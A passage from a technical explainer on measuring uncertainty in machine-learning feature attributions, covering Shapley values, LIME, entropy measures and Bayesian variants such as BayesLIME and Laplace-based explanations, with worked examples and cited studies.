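# Information-theoretic measures of uncertainty in feature attributions

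## What is uncertain about a feature attribution, and what do entropy and mutual information measure?

A feature attribution is a number that represents how much one feature of a model's input contributed to a prediction. People use attributions to explain models too complicated to read directly. A bank may have to give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the refusal, and a doctor may want to know which entries in a patient's record produced a high risk score. For an input with $d$ features, an attribution method returns $d$ numbers, $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. These numbers often change when someone repeats the calculation, retrains the model or switches to another method, although the prediction may not. Information theory is the mathematics of measuring uncertainty, and its quantities entropy, mutual information and relative entropy might express how much the attributions change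 and why.

In an invented example, a model estimates the risk of diabetes from two features, glucose and body mass index (BMI). The predicted risk is 0.60 for a patient with high values of both and 0.10 for a reference patient with average values of both. High glucose with average BMI gives 0.30, and average glucose with high BMI gives 0.20. A feature attribution divides the difference of 0.50 between the two features. Raising glucose alone adds 0.20 and raising BMI alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are high, so it isn't obvious how to divide it between them.

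### Shapley values and LIME

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed in 1953 a way to divide a group's earnings among its members, and it carries over to features. Start from the reference patient and switch the features to the patient's values one at a time. If glucose goes first it adds 0.20, and if it goes second it adds 0.40 (from 0.20 to 0.60). The average, 0.30, is the Shapley value of glucose. BMI adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0.20, and the two sum to 0.50. In general,

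$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The value function $v(S)$ is the rule for what a subset of features, or coalition, is worth. Here it is the model's output with the features in $S$ at the patient's values and the rest at the reference values.

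Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized this idea under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution to the model rises. An exact calculation uses every coalition of features, and 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, so software usually evaluates a sample, for example by drawing feature orders at random. In the diabetes case, each random order gives glucose either 0.20 or 0.40 with equal probability, so a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the mean of $N$ draws has a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.01 after 100 draws.

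LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes another route. It makes $N$ perturbations, which are altered copies of the input with some features removed or changed, and queries the model on each. It gives every copy $z$ a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original input $x$, namely $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Then it fits a linear surrogate model $g$ by minimising

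$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the model and $z'$ is a list of zeros and ones recording which features kept their original values. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. Usually LIME also caps the number of features with a non-zero coefficient, so that a person can read the result.

Suppose each changed feature halves the weight in the diabetes case. The four possible inputs then have weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and least squares gives coefficients of 0.33 for glucose and 0.23 for BMI. With equal weights the coefficients are 0.30 and 0.20, the same as the Shapley values. With a very narrow kernel they approach 0.40 and 0.30. Under the halving weights, the linear fit gives 0.58 for the patient, slightly below the model's prediction of 0.60. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that remove this error. Their Kernel SHAP gives a coalition $S$ the weight $(d-1)/\big[\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)\big]$,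 which is infinite for the empty and the full set, and the regression then returns exact Shapley values if it covers every coalition. LIME and Kernel SHAP both have Bayesian versions, which return a probability distribution over $\phi_j$ instead of a single number.

### Why the number changes

Sampling is the most visible source of variation. If LIME is run twice on the same patient, it draws two sets of perturbations and fits two different lines. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, reran several explainers on a data set of 768 diabetes records and found a standard deviation, averaged over features, of 0.014 for LIME and 0.011 for Kernel SHAP. They set aside the classifier's own uncertainty, so these figures reflect sampling uncertainty. The model is fixed, and the attribution is uncertain only because the software evaluated a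 limited number of perturbations or coalitions. More computing removes this uncertainty, and in the two-feature case four queries are enough to remove it entirely.

Whether a spread of that size matters depends on how close the features' attributions are to each other. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a data set of 45,000 borrowers and ran Kernel SHAP five times per person on a fixed neural network. Each run filled in the absent features from a new random sample of 100 training records. The attribution vectors stayed close together by Euclidean distance, but the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. A lender who reports only the main reason for a refusal would often report a different one on a rerun.

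The model is itself an estimate, because $n$ training examples do not fully determine its parameters $\theta$. The resulting uncertainty in the attributions is model uncertainty. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the closed form $\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. Suppose the coefficient for glucose is 0.006 per unit with a standard error of 0.001, and the patient is 50 units above average. Then $\phi_j$ is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, which more training examples would reduce but more perturbations would not. Model uncertainty can be much larger or much smaller than sampling uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues varied the random seed of the training and, separately, that of the explainer. Retraining generally moved the attributions more on their two small data sets (392 and 988 records), and changing the explainer's seed moved them more on the two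 large ones (about 45,000 each). This is as expected if model uncertainty falls with $n$, though a new seed only partly substitutes for new data, since every retrained model used the same examples.

Training data reduces model uncertainty only where it distinguishes between rival models, so more data does not always help either. If two correlated features are interchangeable, equally good models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can then reflect each fitted model, stay the same after retraining and still put every feature in order. Its example is a credit model whose inputs include annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which typically correlate at 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. Over 20 retrainings, each can come out as the most important feature about half the time. In the paper's idealised account of gradient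 boosting (a method that adds decision trees one after another), the feature that the first tree happens to pick ends up with $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, or 2.8 times at a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8. These results concern importance averaged over a data set, not single predictions, but the mechanism behind them is general.

The uncertainties described so far concern an attribution whose correct value is unknown, but the choice of reference changes the question being asked. If we keep the same diabetes model and patient but compare against someone with average glucose and the same high BMI, BMI now gets 0 and glucose gets 0.40. Neither this result nor the earlier one is an error, because each explains the prediction relative to a different reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example,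 using a linear model of height, weight and gender with an all-zeros reference. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models make identical predictions.

How one averages over absent features matters as much. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider a model that outputs $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. Nearly all the data are at $(x,y) = (1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, where the average output is 2.5. The input to explain is a rare case at $(5,5)$, where the output is 25. One common value function averages the output over the records that match the known features. Only the rare case has $x = 5$ or $y = 5$, so knowing either value gives an output of 25. Each feature therefore gets half of the 22.5 difference from the average, and $x$ gets 11.25 even though the model never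 uses it. If absent features instead take their values from a fixed reference input, $x$ gets zero. Both calculations are exact, and more records from the same population would not make them agree.

Choosing the training distribution as the reference is part of defining the attribution, while approximating that distribution with 100 random records introduces sampling uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues also tried 100 cluster centres in place of random records. The reruns then agreed far better with each other, but they measured a different quantity and moved away from the result for the full training data. For a decision tree on the borrower data, 89% of comparisons with that result showed more disagreement about the top three features than a randomised benchmark, compared with 6% when using random records.

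The neighbourhood that LIME samples is a choice of the same kind. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built synthetic data in which a tree split the inputs into six regions, and three of the eight features mattered in each region. Over 100 runs per point at its default sampling width, LIME tended to select the features that defined the split. They tried a width ten times smaller at one point, and there LIME recovered the three locally important features. The slope differs between a wide neighbourhood and a narrow one, and neither slope is the true one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace disagreements between methods to five such choices: the value function, the reference, the path from reference to input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule by which some methods pass credit backwards through a network.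 They argue that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct.

That seems right to me only as far as definitions go. The reference, the neighbourhood and the method determine which quantity the analyst is estimating. Sampling, retraining and the limits of the training data create uncertainty about that quantity. One could assign probabilities to rival definitions and compute an entropy from them, but no observation would reduce that entropy.

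### Entropy and its relatives

The entropy of a quantity $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$ is the expected value of minus log probability:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x).$$

Base 2 logarithms give results in bits and natural logarithms give them in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, or 0.056 nats, because the outcome is almost certain.

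Attributions are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral over a probability density, called the differential entropy, $h(X) = -\int p(x) \log p(x)\,dx$. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, it equals $\tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e s^2)$ nats and does not depend on the mean. After 100 random orders, the estimate for glucose is roughly Gaussian with $s = 0.01$, which gives −3.19 nats. If risk is measured in percentage points instead, $s$ becomes 1 and the entropy becomes +1.42 nats, although the state of knowledge is the same. Because differential entropy can be negative and depends on the unit of measurement, a single value means little by itself. Differences between entropies measured in the same unit do not depend on which unit is chosen. For example, using four times as many orders halves $s$ and lowers the entropy by one bit in either unit.

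Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one quantity after learning another: $H(X \mid C) = \sum_c p(c)\,H(X \mid C = c)$. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a friend who picks one of two coins with equal probability, the fair one or the one that lands heads 99% of the time, and tosses it. If the coin is known, the entropy of the toss is 0.693 nats for the fair coin and 0.056 nats for the other, so the conditional entropy is their average, 0.375 nats. If the coin is unknown, the probability of heads is 0.745 and the entropy is 0.568 nats.

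The gap between those two figures, 0.193 nats, is the mutual information between the toss and the choice of coin:

$$I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C).$$

Mutual information is the expected reduction in the entropy of one quantity from learning the other. This is an average, so a particular discovery can still increase uncertainty. For example, learning that the friend took the fair coin raises the entropy from 0.568 to 0.693 nats. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero only if the two quantities are independent. For two jointly Gaussian quantities with correlation $\rho$, it is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.51 nats at $\rho = 0.8$. Unlike differential entropy, it does not depend on the units in which the quantities are measured.

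Relative entropy, or KL divergence, compares two distributions for the same quantity:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If a coin is fair and an observer believes it to be the 99% coin, the relative entropy is 1.61 nats. If it is the 99% coin and the observer believes it to be fair, the relative entropy is 0.64 nats. Because relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $s$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the relative entropy is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2s^2$. Two estimates of an attribution centred on 0.30 and 0.32, each with $s = 0.01$, therefore have a relative entropy of 2 nats. Mutual information is the relative entropy of the joint distribution of two quantities from the distribution they would have if they were independent.

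The coin also shows the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that remains even for someone who knows the process. Here it is the average of 0.375 nats left in the toss once the coin is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process, and here it is the 0.193 nats that learning the coin would remove. Koenen and colleagues point out that a planner using forecasts can only hedge against a volatile input but may be able to fix a lack of historical data. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Bounia and colleagues (2025) trace high epistemic uncertainty to a lack of training data or to an input unlike the training data, and propose withholding feature attributions for such predictions.

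An attribution has no inherent randomness like that of the toss. Given the model, the input and the definition, $\phi_j$ is a fixed number, even when the outcomes the model predicts are noisy. Sampling uncertainty and model uncertainty are both epistemic.

### Three quantities called entropy

The main subject here is attribution uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the value of $\phi_j$. The entropy of a probability distribution over possible attributions measures this uncertainty. For glucose, this entropy is −3.19 nats after 100 random orders.

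Predictive entropy is the entropy of the outcome that the model predicts. It is 0.67 nats for the patient with a risk of 0.60 and 0.33 nats for the reference patient with a risk of 0.10. Shapley values can divide that rise among the features if entropy replaces the prediction in the value function. The result is an uncertainty attribution, a term that *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller and Chiaburu, 2026) uses for methods that assign a prediction's uncertainty to its input features. The easily confused term "attribution uncertainty" refers to uncertainty about the contributions themselves, including those in an uncertainty attribution.

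One can also compute an entropy from the attributions themselves by treating each feature's share of the total as a probability. Glucose has 60% of the total and BMI 40%, which gives 0.67 nats. This matches the predictive entropy only because of the numbers chosen for the example. The entropy of the shares is high when many features share the credit and low when one feature has nearly all of it. It would be the same if every attribution were known exactly.

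These quantities can vary independently. Querying all four combinations of glucose and BMI removes the sampling uncertainty about $\phi_j$ but leaves the predictive entropy at 0.67 nats. Conversely, Hwang and colleagues found that feature rankings differed substantially between reruns even for predictions with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, where predictive entropy is low. On the borrower data, several types of model gave less consistent rankings for these confident predictions than for those near 0.5.

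## How do Bayesian methods turn an attribution into a probability distribution?

A Bayesian analysis puts a prior distribution on an unknown quantity and updates it with data to get a posterior distribution. For sampling uncertainty, the unknown is the attribution the explainer would return with unlimited perturbations, and the data are the $N$ queries made so far. For model uncertainty, the unknown is the parameter vector $\theta$, the data are the $n$ training examples, and each plausible $\theta$ gives its own attribution $\phi$. Both analyses produce a mean and a 95% credible interval for $\phi_j$, and they look the same on a plot.

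### A posterior for the surrogate's coefficients

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, built Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP, which they call BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Both keep the weighted linear regression and add a probability model for its errors. For a perturbation $z$, a list of zeros and ones, the output of the black-box model is

$$y = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right).$$

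The error $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the linear surrogate and the model. Its variance grows as the weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls, so the surrogate can have larger errors on distant copies of the input than on near ones. The $\sigma^2$ in this variance is unrelated to the width of LIME's kernel. Each coefficient has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The prior for $\sigma^2$ is an inverse chi-squared distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has two parameters, $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$. The first works like a count of imaginary earlier observations, and the second like their average squared error. Slack and colleagues set both to $10^{-6}$, so this prior has almost no influence.

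The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Put the perturbations in the rows of a matrix $Z$, the outputs in a vector $Y$ and the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $\Pi$. As a function of $\phi$, the product is

$$\exp\!\Big\{-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big[(Y - Z\phi)^\top \Pi\, (Y - Z\phi) + \phi^\top\phi\big]\Big\}.$$

The bracket is quadratic in $\phi$, so completing the square gives a Gaussian:

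$$\phi \mid \sigma^2, Z, Y \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\phi, \sigma^2 V_\phi), \qquad V_\phi = (Z^\top \Pi Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V_\phi Z^\top \Pi Y.$$

The mean $\hat\phi$ is the weighted least-squares solution, which the identity matrix pulls slightly towards zero. It equals the attribution that LIME or Kernel SHAP would return from the same perturbations, if they use the same small penalty. The new part is the spread. It depends on $\sigma^2$, which the data estimate mainly through

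$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\Big[(Y - Z\hat\phi)^\top \Pi\, (Y - Z\hat\phi) + \hat\phi^\top\hat\phi\Big],$$

the weighted mean squared error plus a prior term that fades as $N$ grows. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about $\sigma^2$ turns the Gaussian for each $\phi_j$ into a Student's t distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom, centre $\hat\phi_j$ and squared scale $s^2 (V_\phi)_{jj}$. All of this has a closed form and needs no extra queries. Slack and colleagues explained one ImageNet photograph in about 20 seconds, while a related Bayesian method that estimates its posterior by simulation took 139.

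The error $\varepsilon$ also has a posterior, a t distribution centred on zero with a squared scale close to $s^2$. BayesLIME uses the density of this distribution at zero as a score for how well the surrogate fits. It therefore measures separately how precisely the queries determine the best linear surrogate and how closely that surrogate follows the model.

The intervals can show that a ranking is premature. In one case from COMPAS, a data set of 6,172 criminal defendants, LIME's attributions with 100 perturbations contradicted those with 2,000. The BayesLIME intervals overlapped with 100 perturbations, but with 2,000 they were narrow enough to identify the defendant's sex as the most important feature.

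### How many more perturbations?

The posterior variance also predicts how much more computing a given precision will cost. If each perturbation keeps each feature with probability ½, the diagonal entries of $V_\phi$ are roughly $4/(\bar\pi N)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the mean weight. The variance of $\phi_j$ is then about $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$. Slack and colleagues set this equal to $(W/q)^2$, where $W$ is the interval width the user wants and $q$ is the normal quantile, 1.96 for 95%. After $N_0$ seed perturbations, the number still needed is

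$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2} - N_0.$$

In a hypothetical example, $s^2 = 0.2$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$, $N_0 = 200$ and $W = 0.1$. Dividing the numerator by $\bar\pi$ gives 1.6, and dividing that by $(0.1/1.96)^2 \approx 0.0026$ gives a total of about 615 perturbations. Subtracting the initial 200 leaves about 415 to run.

The paper calls $W$ the width of the interval, but $W/1.96$ is a standard deviation only if $W$ is half the width. After those 615 perturbations, the interval therefore extends 0.1 on each side of the mean and is 0.2 wide. Making the whole interval 0.1 wide requires setting $W = 0.05$, which raises the number of perturbations still needed to about 2,259. Halving the width quadruples the total, so the difference matters to anyone who pays per query.

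The formula also assumes that the seed perturbations estimate $s^2$ well. A value of 0.2 indicates a very poor fit for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. With $s^2 = 0.05$, the total number of perturbations needed would be about 154, so the 200 seeds would be enough. Slack and colleagues tried the formula on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4. Its estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 perturbations, depending on the image and the precision requested, and the resulting intervals were close to the requested size.

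### Calibration, stability and a user study

A 95% credible interval is well calibrated if it contains the true value about 95% of the time. To check this, Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often they contained the coefficients fitted to 10,000 perturbations. They tested random forests on COMPAS and on 1,000 German loan applications, and neural networks on digits and photographs. Coverage ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP, which is good for so few queries. However, the reference coefficients came from the same explainer run for longer, so the test measures sampling uncertainty and would give the same result even if the linear surrogate described the model badly.

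Strong priors worsen calibration. Setting $n_0 = 100$ gives the prior as much weight as the data. At this setting, coverage for one digit fell to 72.2% when the expected error was near zero, and rose to 100% when the expected error was large because the intervals were too wide.

The paper reports a 53% average gain in stability, meaning that nearby inputs get more similar attributions. The score is the largest ratio of the change in $\phi$ to the change in $x$ in a small neighbourhood. The Bayesian versions did significantly better in every comparison except BayesSHAP on the loan data. But BayesLIME and LIME have the same mean on the same perturbations, so the posterior alone can't make the attributions more stable. The gain most likely comes from focused sampling, which the Bayesian versions also used in this experiment. This method directs queries to the perturbations whose outputs the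 surrogate predicts with the least certainty.

The user study tested the score for the surrogate's fit. For each of 15 digits, the researchers produced explanations with different numbers of perturbations, then picked one LIME explanation by its fidelity and one BayesLIME explanation by the density of the error at zero. They hid the parts of the digit that each explanation ranked highest and asked 31 people with a computer science background to guess the digit. A better explanation should make the digit harder to guess. The participants were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME (one-tailed p = 0.028), which is modest evidence that the score picks out better explanations. The study did not test whether people can use credible intervals, because the participants saw only masked digits.

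A prior can stabilise attributions more directly. *BayLIME* (2020) replaces the uninformative prior on the coefficients with one based on outside knowledge, and reports more consistent repeated explanations, less dependence on the kernel settings and higher fidelity. For one coefficient with a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the LIME estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. If the prior for glucose is 0.30 ± 0.02 and a LIME run gives 0.36 ± 0.04, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the posterior is 0.312 ± 0.018. Because the prior is the same in every run, only a fifth of the run-to-run variation remains in the posterior mean. If the prior is wrong, the results are still consistent but too close to the prior. The benefit therefore depends on where the prior comes from, and *BayLIME* leaves more practical ways of obtaining one to future work.

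### Certainty about a line that doesn't fit

As $N$ grows, the BayesLIME posterior shrinks to a point whether or not the model is anywhere near linear. The matrix $Z^\top \Pi Z$ is a sum over perturbations, so its entries grow in proportion to $N$ and those of $V_\phi$ fall like $1/N$. Meanwhile $s^2$ settles at a constant, the weighted mean squared misfit of the best line. The posterior variance is their product and goes to zero. Its centre converges to

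$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - \phi^\top z)^2\big],$$

which exists for a crooked function as much as for a straight one. Each new query helps to locate the best line, and the interval for $\phi$ measures only how well the queries have located it.

In the diabetes example, suppose LIME keeps each feature with probability ½, halves the weight for each changed feature and fits an intercept. After 10,000 perturbations, the posterior for glucose has a mean of 0.333 and a standard deviation of about 0.001, which gives a 95% interval from 0.331 to 0.335. LIME reruns of the same size would vary by the same amount, so the interval is well calibrated in the sense of the coverage test. It excludes the Shapley value of 0.30, as well as the effect of glucose when BMI is high (0.40) and when BMI is average (0.20). The misfit shows up only in the error term, where $s^2$ stays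 at about 0.0011 however many queries follow.

Slack and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the "true feature importance scores" and that the uncertainty of the error term converges to the bias of the linear model. "True" must mean $\phi^*$ here, because in the proof, the model's outputs are a linear function plus errors that average out. This matters more for BayesLIME, whose $\phi^*$ depends on the kernel, than for BayesSHAP, whose $\phi^*$ consists of the Shapley values however badly the linear model fits.

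For a fixed number of perturbations, the interval's width partly reflects the misfit, because it is proportional to $s$. Slack and colleagues built a function from four different planes, so they knew the correct local coefficients, and found that narrower intervals went with more accurate estimates. But if a user responds to a wide interval by running more queries, the interval narrows even though the misfit remains.

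Because BayesSHAP treats misfit as noise, it can also report uncertainty when none remains. In the diabetes case, four queries determine the attribution, but BayesSHAP still returns an interval of positive width because no additive function fits all four outputs. Repeating the same four queries would narrow the interval without adding any information. A probability model that treated the outputs as exact would have no uncertainty left after the fourth query.

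### Drawing models from a posterior

The second kind of posterior keeps the attribution method fixed and varies the model. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) starts with the simplest case, a linear model with Gaussian uncertainty about its coefficients $w$. The attribution $w_j(x_j - \tilde{x}_j)$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the reference input, is a multiple of $w_j$, so it is also Gaussian. In the earlier glucose calculation, a patient 50 units above average got an attribution of 0.30 ± 0.05. A patient 10 units above average would get 0.06 ± 0.01 from the same model, so the spread depends on the input as well as the training data.

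For a neural network the calculation needs simulation. Write $\phi(x;\theta)$ for the attributions that the explainer computes with parameters $\theta$. The posterior over parameters then implies a distribution over attributions,

$$p(\phi \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int \delta\big(\phi - \phi(x;\theta)\big)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\delta$ puts all the probability on a single value. In practice one takes $M$ posterior draws of $\theta$, explains the same prediction with each of the $M$ networks and keeps the results as a sample.

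Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, did this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until the whole output is spread over the pixels. For the posterior they used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random set of units on each pass and treats each resulting network as a draw from the posterior. It works without retraining on any network trained with dropout.

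A hundred heat maps per image are too many to look at, so Bykov and colleagues took percentiles pixel by pixel. If a pixel is positive in the 5th-percentile map, it is positive in 95% of the draws. In a photograph that the network classified as a castle, ordinary relevance propagation also assigned positive relevance to a lamppost. In the 5th-percentile map, the castle stayed positive and the lamppost turned negative. To test the maps, they replaced pixels with random values, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how fast the network's score fell. On 1,000 digits and 300 photographs, the 5th and 25th percentiles identified the most important pixels better than ordinary relevance propagation, while the median performed about the same as the ordinary method.

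A percentile map, though, isn't the explanation of any network. Suppose half the draws give glucose 0.40 and BMI 0.10, and the other half give the reverse. The 5th-percentile map shows 0.10 for both features. No draw gives that pair of values, and they add up to 0.20, not the 0.50 to be explained. The mean has a better justification. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) points out that for a method that is linear in the model's output, the average of the attributions equals the attribution of the averaged prediction. Shapley values are linear in this way. But the mean in this example is 0.25 for each feature, which doesn't describe any of the networks either. When the draws fall into groups like this, clustering them is more informative than any average. The 2021 paper split the explanations of one picture of trousers into seven clusters, each with its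 own pattern of relevant pixels.

The choice of approximate posterior has a large effect. The same paper pasted handwritten digits onto unrelated photographs, so that only the digit could matter, and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on it. The averages over 10,000 images were:

| Posterior | Single network with mean weights | Mean map | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
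| Ensemble of 100 networks | – | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The 5th percentile, intended as the cautious summary, was nearly perfect with the ensemble, but with the Laplace approximation it was worse than the single network. It ranked all the pixels worse than chance under every posterior, with an area under the curve between 0.15 and 0.17, where chance is 0.5. Relevance probably varies more between draws on the digit than on the background, which pushes the 5th percentile of many digit pixels below zero. On lung tissue slides where pathologists had marked the cancer cells, the high percentiles located the cells best, with an area under the curve of 0.72 at the 99th percentile, compared with 0.61 at the 5th and 0.65 for the single network.

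An attribution can have low uncertainty even when the model should not rely on the feature. The 2021 paper also examined a classifier that had learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The watermark stayed highly relevant in the 5th-percentile map, so the posterior correctly indicated, with near certainty, that the model relied on it.

### Approximation error and the Laplace method

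Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out the general theory, which allows any attribution method and any approximate posterior. Let $P$ be the distribution of attributions under the exact posterior and $Q$ the one under the approximation that the software draws from. For one attribution whose possible values span a range $C$, the mean of $M$ draws differs from the exact posterior mean, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by no more than

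$$W_1(P,Q) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

The first term is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn $Q$ into $P$. The second comes from using a finite number of draws. With $C = 1$, $M = 100$ and 95% probability, it is 0.14. That is a worst case, and draws with a standard deviation of 0.05 would give the mean a standard error of only 0.005. More draws shrink only the second term. Estimating the first requires a trustworthy reference distribution, which is usually unavailable for a large network. The bound covers only means and similar smooth summaries, so percentiles and variances need a separate analysis.

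The framework also joins the two kinds of uncertainty. If the explainer is itself random, as LIME is, the variance of $\phi_j$ splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_j) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi_j \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(\phi_j \mid \theta)\big].$$

The first part is model uncertainty and the second is sampling uncertainty. If their standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.01, the total standard deviation is 0.051, and using more perturbations would barely reduce it. Estimating the two parts separately requires running the explainer at least twice on some of the drawn models. Chen, Yu and colleagues ran LIME once per model, which gives only the total.

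Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, apply the framework to an already trained network. The network classifies faults in the mains voltage, such as sags (brief drops) and swells (brief rises), from 640 samples of the waveform. A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters. Its variance is small for parameters where the training loss curves steeply, since the data determine those well. To reduce computation, the method ignores correlations between parameters, so it needs only one pass over the training data. For each of 100 parameter sets drawn from the Gaussian, the explainer slides a window one cycle long over the waveform, sets the samples inside it to zero and records how much the probability of the class falls.

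The spread of this posterior depends heavily on tuning. In the plain Laplace formula, the precision of each parameter (one over its variance) is the curvature of the loss plus the precision of the prior. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi multiply the curvature by $10^{11}$ and set the prior precision to $10^5$, chosen so that the sampled networks would match the accuracy and predictive entropy of the original. This prior precision limits each parameter's standard deviation to about 0.003. The sampled networks average 98.2% accuracy, the same as the original, but the width of the attribution intervals reflects the tuning criterion as much as the 12,960 training waveforms.

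The localisation results are mixed. Across 15 kinds of disturbance, the share of relevance inside the disturbed stretch rose from 0.671 for the single network to 0.691 for the 5th-percentile map, a small but statistically significant gain. It rose more for sags (0.580 to 0.643) and for oscillatory transients (0.639 to 0.727), while swells did best at the 25th percentile (0.449 to 0.612). For interruptions, every percentile did worse than the single network. During an interruption the voltage is already close to zero, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. A posterior over $\theta$ cannot correct this, because the fault is in the choice of reference.

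Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five networks both located the disturbances less well than the single network did. Chen, Yu and colleagues had found that, with a smaller classifier, the mean over an ensemble located them better than a single network. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest that combining an ensemble's members blurs the map because they rely on different parts of the signal, while the Laplace draws all stay close to one trained network. If that is right, the ensemble's disagreement is real model uncertainty, and the Laplace method looks sharper partly because it omits that disagreement.

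The band between the 5th and 95th percentiles has guaranteed coverage of about 90%, but only for one further draw from the same approximate posterior. It is an inconsistent warning sign. Adding heavy noise cut accuracy from 98% to 12% but widened the average band only from 0.117 to 0.155. The band distinguished real field recordings from the synthetic training signals better than predictive entropy did (area under the curve 0.73 against 0.61). It was near chance at detecting signals at the wrong mains frequency, while predictive entropy reached 0.73 to 0.80. One explanation with 100 draws takes 7,400 passes through the network, or 12.8 seconds on an ordinary processor.

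### Shapley values that are exactly Gaussian

Gaussian process models give a distribution over Shapley values without posterior draws. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel function specifies how strongly the values at two inputs correlate. After training, the process has a posterior mean function $\tilde m$ and a posterior covariance function $\tilde k$. *Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) uses both functions in a method called GP-SHAP.

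Their value function is the expected output given the known features, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. This is an average of values of $f$, and an average of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian. Shapley values are weighted sums of the $v(S)$, so they are Gaussian too. Collect the values of all $2^d$ coalitions in a vector $\mathbf v$, and let $A = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W$ be the matrix of the Kernel SHAP regression, where $Z$ now lists every coalition and $W$ holds the weights. Then $\phi = A\mathbf v$, and

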